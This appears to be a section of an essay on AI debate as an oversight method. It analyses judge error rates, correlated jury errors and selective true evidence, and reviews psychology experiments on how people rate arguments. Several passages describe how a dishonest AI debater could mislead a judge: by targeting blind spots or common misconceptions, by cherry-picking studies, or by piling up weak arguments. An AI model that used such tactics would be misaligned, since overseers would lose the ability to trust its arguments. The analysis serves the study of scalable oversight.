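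Irving's general result is that, if the debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε share of questions. A win for Alice is therefore good evidence that her statement is true if the assumption about ε holds, but a win for Bob may only mean that her argument was fragile.

No one could write out Bob's rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate, much as in cross-examination, and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The experimenter can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't flag too many. But this requires Bob to work out much of his strategy before the debate begins.

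It is also unclear whether ε is the share of errors on questions that people normally encounter or on questions that trained debaters put to the judge. In the example with 100 kinds of question, the judge is wrong on 1% of the first set and nearly all of the second. Irving warns that debaters could concentrate on strange questions that lie mostly within the small share people get wrong. Psychologists can measure how often people err on normal questions, but those measurements won't show that the assumption holds in a debate.

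Researchers can at least see which questions trained debaters ask. They could take a random sample, have teams of experts spend much longer on each question, and compare the experts' answers with the judge's. If they found no errors in 300 sampled questions, they could be about 95% confident that the judge's error rate on such questions was below 1%. That figure would apply only until further training changed the debaters' questions, and the comparison would miss any error that the experts shared with the judge.

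Another suggestion, from the discussion under Irving's post, is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task and then lower it a little. This finds how much error the method can tolerate, but the judge may make more errors than that. A commenter also pointed out that questions about a narrow topic could make up less than ε of all questions. If only 80 of the 10,000 questions concerned fusion, Bob could overwrite every answer about fusion, and Alice could never prove anything about the reactor.

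### Juries

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors that jurors share.

Suppose three jurors are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single juror.

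Steering the debate toward questions that suit a dishonest debater makes a bigger difference. The table compares three-person juries on an even mix of questions and on the kind that suits a dishonest debater best. In the first row, each juror has a 20% chance of making a random error on any question. In the other rows, each juror always gets a fixed 20% of the kinds of question wrong.

| Jurors' errors | Majority right, mixed questions | Majority right, worst kind of question |
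|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Same blind spots | 80% | 0% |
| Blind spots unrelated to each other | 89.6% | 0% |
| Blind spots that never overlap | 100% | 100% |

The first and third juries are equally accurate on mixed questions, but a debater can defeat the third whenever it finds one of the 10.4% of questions on which two jurors share a blind spot. With eleven jurors of this sort, the majority would be wrong on only about 1.2% of the kinds of question. A debater would have more trouble finding one of these, but could exploit it just as effectively.

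One way to avoid this is to draw three new jurors at random for every debate, so that the debater can't know which kinds of question will fool them. If each kind fools 20% of the people in the pool, a jury deciding by majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, whichever kind the debater chooses.

Random selection fails if most of the pool gets a question wrong. If 60% of people share a misconception, a single juror is wrong 60% of the time, a jury of three deciding by majority vote is wrong 64.8% of the time, and a jury of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse, and it would give a debater trained in front of large juries an incentive to look for common misconceptions.

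Juries of AI models have this problem to an extreme degree. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the correlation between jurors' errors reduces the benefit of voting. It implies that K jurors are worth about

K / [1 + (K − 1) × correlation]

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 among jurors that all used the same Qwen3 model. At 0.95, three jurors are worth 1.03 independent ones, and no number of jurors is worth more than 1.05.

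Mixing different models as judges helps little. The best of ten mixed juries in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheaper kind of AI judge made 83 confident errors on items that all the other judges had also scored, and a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them.

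Human jurors can be more varied, but they can also talk each other into mistakes. AISI lists two open questions about juries: whether discussion helps, and whether confident judges' votes should get more weight. Carro and colleagues have since tried several kinds of jury and had more success with people than with AI models.

### Misleading a judge with true evidence

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false, by choosing which true evidence to present. Even a judge who knows exactly how strong each piece of evidence is may reach the wrong conclusion by ignoring how the debater chose it.

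Suppose twenty independent studies bear on a question with two possible answers, and each study has a 2/3 chance of favouring the true one. A study that favours an answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. An advocate who has read all twenty shows the judge five that favour her answer. A naive judge who starts at even odds multiplies the five likelihood ratios, gets 32, and becomes 97% confident in that answer.

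But an advocate for either answer could probably have found five favourable studies. The chance that at least five of the twenty favour the advocate's answer is almost 1 if that answer is true, and still about 0.85 if it is false. A judge who knows how the advocate chose the studies should therefore use a likelihood ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and end up 54% confident in the advocate's answer.

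Now suppose two debaters argue for opposite answers, and each can show up to five studies. If both show five, the judge learns only that each answer has between 5 and 15 studies in its favour. This is equally likely whichever answer is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The judge gets evidence about which answer is true only when one debater has fewer than five studies to show. If a debater can find only four, the judge can infer that the other sixteen favour the opponent.

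| What the judge sees | Naive ratio | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate shows five studies | 32 | 1.18 |
| Both debaters show five | 1 | 1 |
| One debater shows five, the other can find only four | 2 | 4,096 |

Adding an opponent removes the naive judge's error in the second row but does not help anyone find the truth. The false side runs out of studies only about 15% of the time, so even an ideal judge who started at even odds would be right only about 58% of the time. If each debater could show ten studies, one side would usually run out, and the judge would be right about 94% of the time. A judge who read five randomly chosen studies without a debate would be right 79% of the time, so in this example a small random sample is better than a short debate between well-informed opponents.

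Economists have studied the same problem as one of disclosure. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider a decision-maker who relies on people who can withhold facts but can't lie. A sceptical decision-maker can assume that any fact these people withhold is unfavourable to them. If an advocate could show as many of the twenty studies as she liked and showed only five, a sceptical judge would infer that the other fifteen went against her, making the ratio 2⁵/2¹⁵, or about 1/1,000. She would do better to show every favourable study she had, and the judge could count them.

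This scepticism works only if the judge knows how much evidence exists and the advocate has room to present it. If she can cite only five studies, she has an excuse for leaving out the rest. Milgrom and Roberts also show that competition between people with opposed interests can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication, and supporters of debate hope for the same effect.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which the judge makes no mistake and nothing is hidden from the judge. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works, starts with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches 50%.

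With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result therefore implies a 50% probability of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people while knowing that half of them are innocent. The judge is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

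The naive judge of the twenty studies used the wrong likelihood ratio and could correct it. But the judge in the trial already used the right one, and better reasoning can't make up for evidence that someone else chose not to collect. Another investigation would help, perhaps one by a defence lawyer who looks again at the people the first investigation incriminated.

### Replies

Debate provides something like that defence lawyer, since an opponent who notices missing evidence has a reason to mention it. If one side cites five favourable studies, the opponent can reply that there are twenty studies and thirteen go the other way. If the judge can check this, the ratio is 2¹³/2⁷, or 64 in the opponent's favour. A debate that lets the opponent report the full count would be much more informative than one that only lets each side add examples.

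But the opponent has to know about the missing evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Carro and colleagues reported that, on tasks where researchers can check the answers, debate helped a weak judge recognise correct ones only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also has to accept the correction, and a judge with a firm misconception may side with the debater who repeats it.

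Instructions can guard against some predictable errors. One set of instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* told an AI judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced mathematical result without proving it, because the debater might have made the result up. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that has human judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. In their study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations. The people who cited physical evidence may have been more careful, so telling everyone to look at it might not have the same effect.

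Giving judges more time to check doesn't reliably correct their errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to assess an AI system's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. All of them could research the answers online, and half also received guidance from the AI system on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the system's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The experiment didn't involve debate, and an opposing debater might have pointed participants to contrary evidence. Still, extra effort can strengthen a systematic error when people look mainly for confirmation.

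Michael and colleagues propose training skilled people as judges by having them practise giving accurate probabilities, with continuous feedback. Their verdicts on a wide variety of debates would then be used to train an AI judge, which could decide far more debates than people could. The AI debaters would learn by arguing in front of the AI judge. But it would have errors of its own as well as any it learned from the human judges, and the debaters would have many chances to find them. Michael and colleagues therefore want people to keep correcting the AI judge as the debaters improve and move on to new subjects. The plan depends on those people being able to tell when an argument deserved to win.

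## Can people tell strong arguments from weak ones?

People can correct an AI judge only if they can tell a strong argument from a weak one. Psychologists have tested this by writing two versions of an argument, one of which should be stronger according to Bayes' theorem, and asking people to rate them.

### Experiments on arguments from ignorance

Oaksford and Hahn published the first of these experiments in 2004. Participants read dialogues on two topics, one of which was whether a drug has side effects. The speaker cited either one study or fifty, the evidence was either positive or negative, and the listener began with a stronger or weaker belief in the conclusion. Participants found fifty studies more convincing than one and positive evidence more convincing than negative. They also thought that a listener who already leaned towards the conclusion should end up more convinced of it.

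Hahn and colleagues conceded that the difference between fifty studies and one seems impossible to ignore, so in 2005 they tested a subtler one with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Adam is fairly convinced that privatising public transport is beneficial. Brenda tells him he can be certain, because she read an interview in which members of a non-governmental research body said so. In another version, she relies on a television interview with passers-by. Other dialogues dealt with cloning, international environmental law, and the roles of nature and nurture in learning a language. Each participant rated all 32 versions for how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (totally).

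| What varied | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less reliable source | 5.58 | 3.21 | 2.37 |
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 | 4.27 | 0.26 |
| Listener "fairly convinced" or only "sort of" believing at the start | 4.47 | 4.32 | 0.15 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts, but the last one was surprisingly small. If "fairly convinced" means 75% sure, "sort of" believing means 60% sure, and Brenda's report has a likelihood ratio of 2, Adam should end up 86% sure in the first case and 75% sure in the second. That is a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale. The actual difference was about a seventh of that.

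Participants may have thought the two phrases meant nearly the same thing, or they may have rated how good Brenda's argument was instead of how convinced Adam should be after hearing it. The average of 3.21 for the less reliable sources suggests the second explanation, since it seems very low for a listener who already somewhat believed the claim and then heard only support for it.

In a second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, Hahn and colleagues included arguments that infer a claim from the lack of a denial, as the ghost argument does. They used four sources that differ in epistemic closure: a library catalogue, a patient's hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a railway timetable. For the newspaper archive, the question was whether two countries had a secret treaty. The argument that they did was either that an article reported the treaty or that no article denied it. The argument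 that they didn't was either that an article denied the treaty or that no article reported it. Each student saw one of these four forms for each source.

A source's silence was always less convincing than a direct statement that something was true, but some silences convinced the students more than others. On average, they rated the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the catalogue didn't mark it as missing at 6.16, and the argument that it was missing because the catalogue didn't list it as there at only 4.0. For the hospital notes and the timetable, the order was reversed. This makes sense if the students were thinking about what each source normally records. A library catalogue usually marks books that are out on loan, but a timetable doesn't list the stations where a train fails to stop.

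This is better evidence for the Bayesian account than the preference for fifty studies, because a simple rule such as "more is better" wouldn't predict it. However, Hahn and colleagues judged how complete each source was themselves instead of asking the students. They also point out that ghost-type arguments averaged 3.36, significantly above zero, but this means little on a scale that started at zero.

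Harris and colleagues asked people for their probabilities in an experiment on a reference letter for James, an aspiring mathematician. The 95 participants, all undergraduates, read his university application and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. They then read that he was punctual and did his best to look smart. When his maths teacher made these remarks, the ratings fell. When the remarks came from a tutor who met him once a term, the ratings didn't reliably change. The same remarks raised the ratings when the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability at length.

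The last result counts against the idea that people simply average the evidence they hear. If they did, adding weak praise to strong praise would have lowered the average.

### Experiments on slippery slopes and circular arguments

Hahn and Oaksford extended this work in 2007 to circular arguments and slippery slopes. They tested whether the factors in their Bayesian account affected people's judgements, and concluded that the account could cover everyday argument in general.

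The most detailed results concern slippery slopes. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) varied how likely the bad outcome was and how bad it would be. Sixty psychology undergraduates each rated four arguments from 0 to 10. One argument opposed legalising voluntary euthanasia. In some versions the bad outcome was more "medical murder", and in others it was that patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. Comments from the British Medical Association made the outcome seem either likely, for example by warning that clear guidelines would be difficult to write, or unlikely, for example by promising strict ones. The likelihood and the badness of the outcome each changed the ratings by about a point.

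Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, repeated the experiment three times with slightly different topics.

| Participants | Likely outcome | Unlikely outcome | Very bad outcome | Moderately bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 undergraduates | 5.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 80 undergraduates | 5.05 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 97 sixth-form students | 6.05 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

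The pattern is very consistent, but one prediction failed. In decision theory, expected harm is probability multiplied by harm, so likelihood should matter more when the outcome is worse. If a policy raises the chance of a disaster from 20% to 60%, expected harm rises by 4 units if the disaster is worth 10 units, but only by 2 if it is worth 5. Corner pooled all 313 participants and found no such effect. The sixth-form students showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Likelihood raised their ratings by about 1.5 points when the outcome was moderately bad, but by only 0.7 when it was very bad.

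The pooled result doesn't prove that people added when they should have multiplied. If each doubling of the expected harm raises a rating by the same amount, as on the log-odds scale, multiplying the harm by the probability affects ratings in the same way as adding a separate contribution from each. Nobody knows how participants turned their sense of an argument's strength into a number from 0 to 10, so these ratings can't show whether they added or multiplied.

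Corner found a clearer departure from decision theory in another experiment, on arguments that warned of bad consequences. People's judgments of how bad an outcome would be seemed to depend partly on how much they would have to give up to avoid it. A careful judge would estimate these two quantities separately.

People also seem to have a sensible idea of what makes some slippery slope arguments stronger than others. In the second experiment in Corner and colleagues' 2006 article, 60 students read about a Finnish scheme that protected places with unusually many species of large animal. Places with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and places with 114 and 149 had not. The students judged whether a place with 179 should qualify. When another place with 194 had just qualified, 11 of 15 students said yes. When the other place had 218, none of 15 did, presumably because 179 is closer to 149 than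 to 218.

The remaining students rated a slippery slope argument that the other place should not be protected because the place with 179 species would be next. They gave it an average of 4.0 when the other place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The argument was more convincing to them in the case where their fellow students were more likely to extend protection to the place with 179 species. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, used three experiments to argue that this blurring of categories gives some slippery slope arguments an objective basis.

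Another of Corner's experiments found the same thing without numbers. In it, 52 students rated the argument that a lighter sentence for one kind of assault on an imaginary island would lead to a lighter sentence for assault with a gun. They rated it 5.02 when the first assault involved a knife and 2.66 when it involved no weapon.

Only a few lines of research have still looked at what makes people accept slippery slope arguments, according to *And the next thing you know* (Anderson and colleagues, 2025). PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking* describes research in which conservatives accepted these arguments more readily than liberals did, apparently because they relied more on intuition. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that either group reasoned badly, because someone who thinks small changes in the law often lead to large ones should find such arguments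 stronger.

### Do better arguments change people's minds?

A person might rate an argument as strong and still not change their mind. Corner tested this by asking 80 students how good or bad it would be to introduce voluntary identity cards in the UK, again from 0 to 10. After some unrelated tasks, the students read one of two arguments against the cards. In the strong one, the cards would probably become compulsory, with a £1,000 fine for not carrying one. In the weak one, the House of Lords would resist compulsory cards, and people without theirs would have 28 days to show it at a police station. Support fell by 1.25 points after the strong argument but only 0.25 after the weak one. The two arguments differed both in how likely compulsory cards were and in how bad they would be, so the experiment can't separate those effects.

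Evidence quality made less difference in an experiment with 237 Americans and 231 Britons, who read claims such as "playing computer games improves people's sense of direction." For this claim, the strong evidence was either a study in which 78% of 314 people benefited or a supporting statement from a professor of game research. The weak evidence was either a study in which 35% of 46 people benefited or a supporting statement from a professor of linguistics. On a five-point scale from very improbable to very probable, strong evidence raised belief by an average of 0.32 points compared with no evidence, and weak evidence raised it by 0.15.

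Only the British participants made a statistically significant distinction between strong and weak evidence. The Americans' averages differed in the same direction, and nobody has found a convincing cultural reason for the difference between the two groups. British participants who better understood why larger samples are stronger evidence distinguished more sharply between strong and weak statistics.

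A meta-analysis combined these results with those of similar experiments in France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey, for a total of 26 comparisons. The average correlation between an argument's quality and people's acceptance of its claim was about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25). This roughly means that if one person reads the better version of an argument and another reads the worse version, there is a 61% chance that the first will accept the claim more, compared with 50% if quality had no effect.

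That effect is small, but perhaps no smaller than it should be. A linguistics professor's opinion about computer games is still some evidence, so the two versions may not have differed much in strength. The experimenters decided which version was better using the critical questions from Walton's argument schemes, which don't measure how much better it was.

### The elaboration likelihood model

People may also fail to tell strong arguments from weak ones because they aren't paying attention. The elaboration likelihood model, proposed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, predicts this for people who don't care about the issue. Petty and Cacioppo held that people must also be able to follow an argument before they will weigh it. The Bayesian account doesn't include interest or ability as conditions for weighing an argument.

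Madsen and Wong tested the two theories against each other with 260 native English speakers. Participants read about women who were choosing headphones, hiking shoes, an investment or a racehorse to bet on. In each story, a man recommended one option, offering either data or personal opinion. He was either well-meaning and knowledgeable or deceptive and poorly informed. Half the participants read that the women knew a lot about the subject and cared about the decision, and the other half that they knew and cared little. Participants then estimated how likely each woman was to follow the advice.

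These estimates, assumed to start at 50%, rose by an average of 11 percentage points after strong arguments and fell by 1 after weak ones. Reliable speakers raised them by 26 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 17. The women's motivation and knowledge made almost no difference. A statistical model that included these two factors explained 56% of the variation in the answers, compared with 55% for a model without them. Madsen and Wong concluded that the results strongly supported the Bayesian model and gave little support to its rival.

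The elaboration likelihood model did better than the Bayesian account on one point. In the Bayesian account, argument quality should matter more when the speaker is reliable. Participants followed this pattern only when the woman was motivated and knowledgeable. Argument quality then made a difference of 19 points with a reliable speaker and 8 with an unreliable one. Madsen and Wong suggest that it takes extra effort to work out how the speaker and the argument affect each other.

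The experiment is not a very good test of the elaboration likelihood model, because it varied how motivated the women in the stories were, not the participants. Participants who read about a woman who cared deeply about headphones may not have cared themselves. A better test would give some participants a personal stake in the answer. The speaker's reliability may also have seemed to matter more than the quality of the argument because the stories included two statements about reliability and only one about argument quality.

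For AI debate, judges' ability to follow an argument is probably a bigger worry than their motivation. Researchers can pay judges for correct verdicts, but they can't easily teach them the physics needed to follow a dispute about fusion. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, judges who can't follow the dispute will rely on how credible each debater sounds, and a debater can sound credible whichever side it is assigned.

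### Right direction, wrong size?

People's judgements in these experiments mostly moved in the right direction, but it's much harder to say whether they moved by the right amount. If each of the fifty studies that found no side effects has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the drug being safe, one study should raise a person's confidence from 50% to 75%, and fifty independent studies should make that person practically certain. But if all fifty used the same faulty method, together they may provide little more evidence than one. A rating of 8 out of 10 could therefore be far too low or about right, depending on assumptions that the experiments didn't measure.

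Harris and colleagues came closest to checking the size. After rating James, the participants estimated how likely the writer would have been to praise his mathematical ability, deny it or say nothing, both if he was good at maths and if he wasn't. Harris and colleagues put each person's estimates into Bayes' theorem and compared the result with that person's rating. The correlation was 0.43, so the theorem accounted for about 18% of the variation in the ratings. This is respectable for a test with no adjustable numbers, although the test treated being good at maths as the same as deserving a place.

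This figure is much lower than the roughly 85% that Madsen and Wong report for their own Bayesian predictions. One probable reason is that averages over many people hide individual errors. A debate often has only one judge, so the lower figure may be more relevant to AI oversight.

All but 4 of 62 people gave probabilities that implied James's rating should fall, including at least 26 of the 31 who had read the tutor's letter. Yet the average rating in the tutor's group didn't reliably fall. Either the probabilities implied falls too small to detect, or people didn't fully act on them.

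In the best-known experiments on how much people change their beliefs, which use bags of coloured chips, people usually end up less sure than they should be under Bayes' theorem. Psychologists call this conservatism.

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, review the explanations. People may misjudge how much evidence each chip provides, combine the chips badly, stick to their first impression or avoid answers at the ends of the scale. Corner and colleagues develop the explanation given earlier, that people distrust the experimenter.

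How best to train debate judges depends on why they underreact to evidence. If they distrust the debaters, a way to check quotations and sources should help. If they dislike extreme numbers, they could give odds instead of percentages. Corner and colleagues mention a remedy that would be easy to try in either case. The psychologist Lola Lopes brought people closer to Bayes' theorem by having them first decide which side a piece of evidence favoured, and then how strongly.

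People can also overreact to evidence, particularly if they neglect how improbable a claim was to begin with. In the earlier drug test example, the drug had only a 10% chance of being toxic before the test. Someone who ignored this and started from even odds would put the chance after the test at 87.5% instead of 43.8%. In Hahn and colleagues' experiment, the listener's starting belief had only a tiny effect on participants' ratings. Participants may have neglected it in this way, or they may have been rating the argument alone.

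### What a debate judge would need

Suppose a judge starts at even odds. The honest debater makes one strong argument, with a likelihood ratio of 16, and the dishonest debater makes three independent weak ones, each with a ratio of 1.5 in the other direction. The table compares three ways of weighing these arguments.

| How the judge weighs the arguments | Value given to the strong argument | Value given to each weak argument | Final belief in the honest side |
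|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 16 | 1.5 | 83% |
| Halves every argument on the log scale | 4 | 1.22 | 69% |
| Underrates only the strong argument | 3 | 1.5 | 47% |

The second judge is much too cautious but still picks the right side. The third judge ranks the strong argument above each of the weak ones, and so would do well in most of the experiments above, but picks the wrong side. A dishonest debater facing such a judge could win by making many weak points.

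Distrust leads to this uneven weighing because it reduces the weight of strong evidence far more than that of weak evidence. Discounting evidence is reasonable when the speaker might have invented it, but a mistake when the judge has already checked it.

In most of these experiments, participants read a few lines of dialogue and said how convinced somebody else should be, which helps to keep their own opinions out of the answer. A debate judge has to decide what to believe personally, so belief bias may have more influence. Belief bias can also affect judgements about other people. In *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, participants who knew whether someone's conclusion was true let that knowledge affect how reasonable they thought the person had been.

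The experimenters also tried to make the weak arguments recognisably weak. Before the American and British experiment, they checked that people saw the professors with relevant expertise as better qualified, and rewrote the example that failed this check. A debater trained to win would instead keep the weak arguments that judges mistook for strong ones, so ratings of honest examples probably overstate how well people would judge such a debater's arguments.

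Another difficulty is that participants already knew a lot about the things they were judging. Students could tell what it meant when a timetable didn't mention something because they had used timetables. A judge who knows nothing about fusion can't say how often a failed reactor would still produce a high neutron count, so they can't work out how strong a high count is as evidence. The opposing debater could supply that figure, but the judge would then have to trust someone who had been assigned a side.

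## Is it a mistake to judge an argument by what one already believes?

Few judges come to a debate without an opinion, and people tend to rate an argument higher when they already agree with its conclusion. Psychologists usually study this belief bias with formal arguments. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, because the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. People are more likely to call such an argument valid when they believe its conclusion, which is a mistake, because the truth of a conclusion doesn't show that it follows from the premises. The conclusions of everyday arguments never follow with certainty, so it is harder to say what the mistake would be in judging them this way.

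### Ratings of political arguments

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2025) reports three experiments in which people were asked how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistics or causes, for example that the US gun homicide rate is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. Bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

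In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants rated the good arguments higher, but they also preferred arguments they agreed with. In the first experiment, belief had roughly three times the effect of quality. Participants had given their opinions first, which might have led them to think those opinions should count, so in the second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

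The third experiment compared two kinds of bad argument. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with 152 Americans. An inconsistent argument gave reasons for its conclusion, then reasons against it, then another reason for it. An appeal to authority relied on an endorsement, such as President Biden's support for legal abortion. Participants rated each claim on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true", and each argument on a six-point scale. Each step towards agreement with a conclusion raised the argument's rating by about 0.325 points. The last column of the table uses that figure to convert each effect into steps of belief.

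| Comparison | Difference in rating | Equivalent steps of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Good or inconsistent argument | 0.79 | 2.4 |
| Inconsistent argument or appeal to authority | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| Good argument or appeal to authority | 1.45 | 4.5 |
| Strongest agreement or strongest disagreement | 1.95 | 6 |

The finding that belief matters more than quality comes from comparing people at opposite ends of the scale. Two people who are two steps apart would differ by only 0.65 points, less than half the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. That gap also depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments.

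Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people preferred inconsistent arguments to appeals to authority. This surprised them, and they suggest that readers overlooked the inconsistencies, but the preference makes sense in Bayesian terms. If an argument contains two independent reasons for its conclusion and one against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in its own direction, the combined ratio is still 3 in favour. An appeal to Biden's endorsement of legal abortion has a ratio close to 1, because a Democratic president would probably support it whether or not he was right.

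Belief bias may arise because an argument people agree with reminds them of other things they know in its favour, which they then credit to the argument. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, tested this with 112 Americans. Belief again had a larger effect (1.2 points from one end of the scale to the other) than quality did (0.68 points between good and inconsistent arguments). The participants then took a surprise memory test. If the explanation were right, they should have been more likely to say they had seen a statement if they agreed with it, even when it was new. For good arguments, agreement made no difference. For inconsistent ones, it raised their confidence that they had seen the statement by only 0.24 points on a six-point scale. The researchers suspect that people partly update their beliefs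 rationally and partly replace a hard question about the evidence with an easier one about whether they agree.

People with strong beliefs aren't necessarily worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann sorted people's ratings of arguments into "strong" and "weak" and applied signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish good arguments from bad ones separately from how readily they call any argument strong. People with stronger beliefs distinguished them better, but an analysis of the original ratings found no such effect.

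The two methods can disagree because signal detection theory counts a difference near the ends of a scale as larger than the same difference near the middle. Suppose one group calls 65% of good arguments and 35% of bad ones strong, and another group calls 90% and 60% strong. The gap is 30 points in both groups, but the usual signal detection score is 0.77 for the first and 1.03 for the second. So the finding depends on which scale better reflects how well people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and the data don't show which scale does.

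### Longer scrutiny for unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people judge arguments they dislike. They asked 54 University of Michigan students to rate short arguments for and against seven positions, such as abolishing the death penalty. The students had given their own opinions four to six weeks earlier. Edwards and Smith told them to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought it was true.

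On five of the seven issues, students spent significantly longer reading unwelcome arguments and rated them about half as strong as welcome ones. The two exceptions, the death penalty for under-16s and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol, were among the issues the students knew least about. When the students later listed their thoughts about a conclusion, they raised more objections if they disagreed with it.

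In a second experiment, 85 Brown University students with similar knowledge of the death penalty considered one argument for abolishing it. Those who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.2 thoughts, compared with 3.5 for those who agreed. Students with strong feelings on the subject were especially likely to repeat the same objection in different words when they disagreed.

Edwards and Smith think the extra scrutiny can be rational. Looking for a flaw takes effort, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. Scientists do the same when they recheck an experiment that gave an unexpected result but accept one that gave the predicted result. But the students who repeated themselves were not being rational if they counted each repetition as a new objection.

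Even when each decision about what to check is sensible, the overall judgment can be badly biased. Suppose a person reads ten independent arguments on each side of a question, and each seems to have a likelihood ratio of 3. Five on each side contain a hidden flaw that makes them worthless, so the two sides really balance. The person checks only the arguments against their own view, finds four of the flaws and discards those arguments. That leaves ten arguments against six, a combined likelihood ratio of 3⁴, or 81, in favour of what the person already believed. Someone who began 75% sure would end up 99.6% sure, and an equally confident opponent who did the same would become just as sure of the opposite. To avoid this, both would have to give less weight to the arguments they hadn't checked. A debate can help because the opposing debater has a reason to look for flaws in the arguments that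 the judge would have accepted without checking.

### The Bayesian defence of prior belief

Bayes' theorem requires people to use their prior beliefs when they decide how probable a conclusion is. Suppose a believer who is 90% sure of a claim and a sceptic who is 10% sure both hear an argument for it, and both apply the correct likelihood ratio. The table shows how sure each should be afterwards, and how far each should move on the base-2 log-odds scale.

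| Argument | Believer, from 90% | Sceptic, from 10% | Shift in log odds, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (ratio 1.2) | 92% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Strong (ratio 3) | 96% | 25% | 1.58 |

If the two rated each argument by how convinced they were after hearing it, the believer's ratings would be at least 70 points higher than the sceptic's, while the stronger argument would be rated at most 13 points higher than the weaker one. An experimenter would find that belief affected the ratings far more than argument quality did, even though both people had reasoned perfectly and moved by the same amount. A large belief effect is therefore not by itself evidence of bad reasoning.

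This explanation implies that participants answered a different question from the one they were asked. Edwards and Smith twice reminded their participants that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding an argument strong. Someone who can't separate the two may still update their beliefs correctly, but would be a poor judge of the quality of debaters' arguments.

Prior beliefs can also rightly affect trust. In the earlier example of a speaker who either reports the truth or tosses a coin, the hearer's trust fell from 50% to 17% after an unexpected claim. The sceptic is in the same position as that hearer. The believer expected the claim, so the believer's trust in the same speaker should rise from 50% to 64%. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 for both of them, so they agree about how far it should change a person's belief, but they should disagree sharply if an experimenter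 asks whether the evidence came from a good source.

The sceptic would be wrong to use the lower trust to discount the same statement again. Doing so would cut the statement's likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.4 and leave the sceptic at 13% instead of the correct 25%, because the sceptic's doubts about the claim would count twice, once in the prior and once in the ratio. The lower trust should affect only how the sceptic weighs what the speaker says next. If the next statement is on an unrelated subject, its ratio should be about 4.6 for the believer and 1.4 for the sceptic.

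### How much the defence covers

Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, point out that many well-known studies of this bias measured how people rated evidence rather than how they changed their beliefs. They also review the supposed backfire effect, in which people become more confident after seeing evidence against their view. People usually move towards the evidence, even when they dislike it. Wood and Porter looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, and found no cases.

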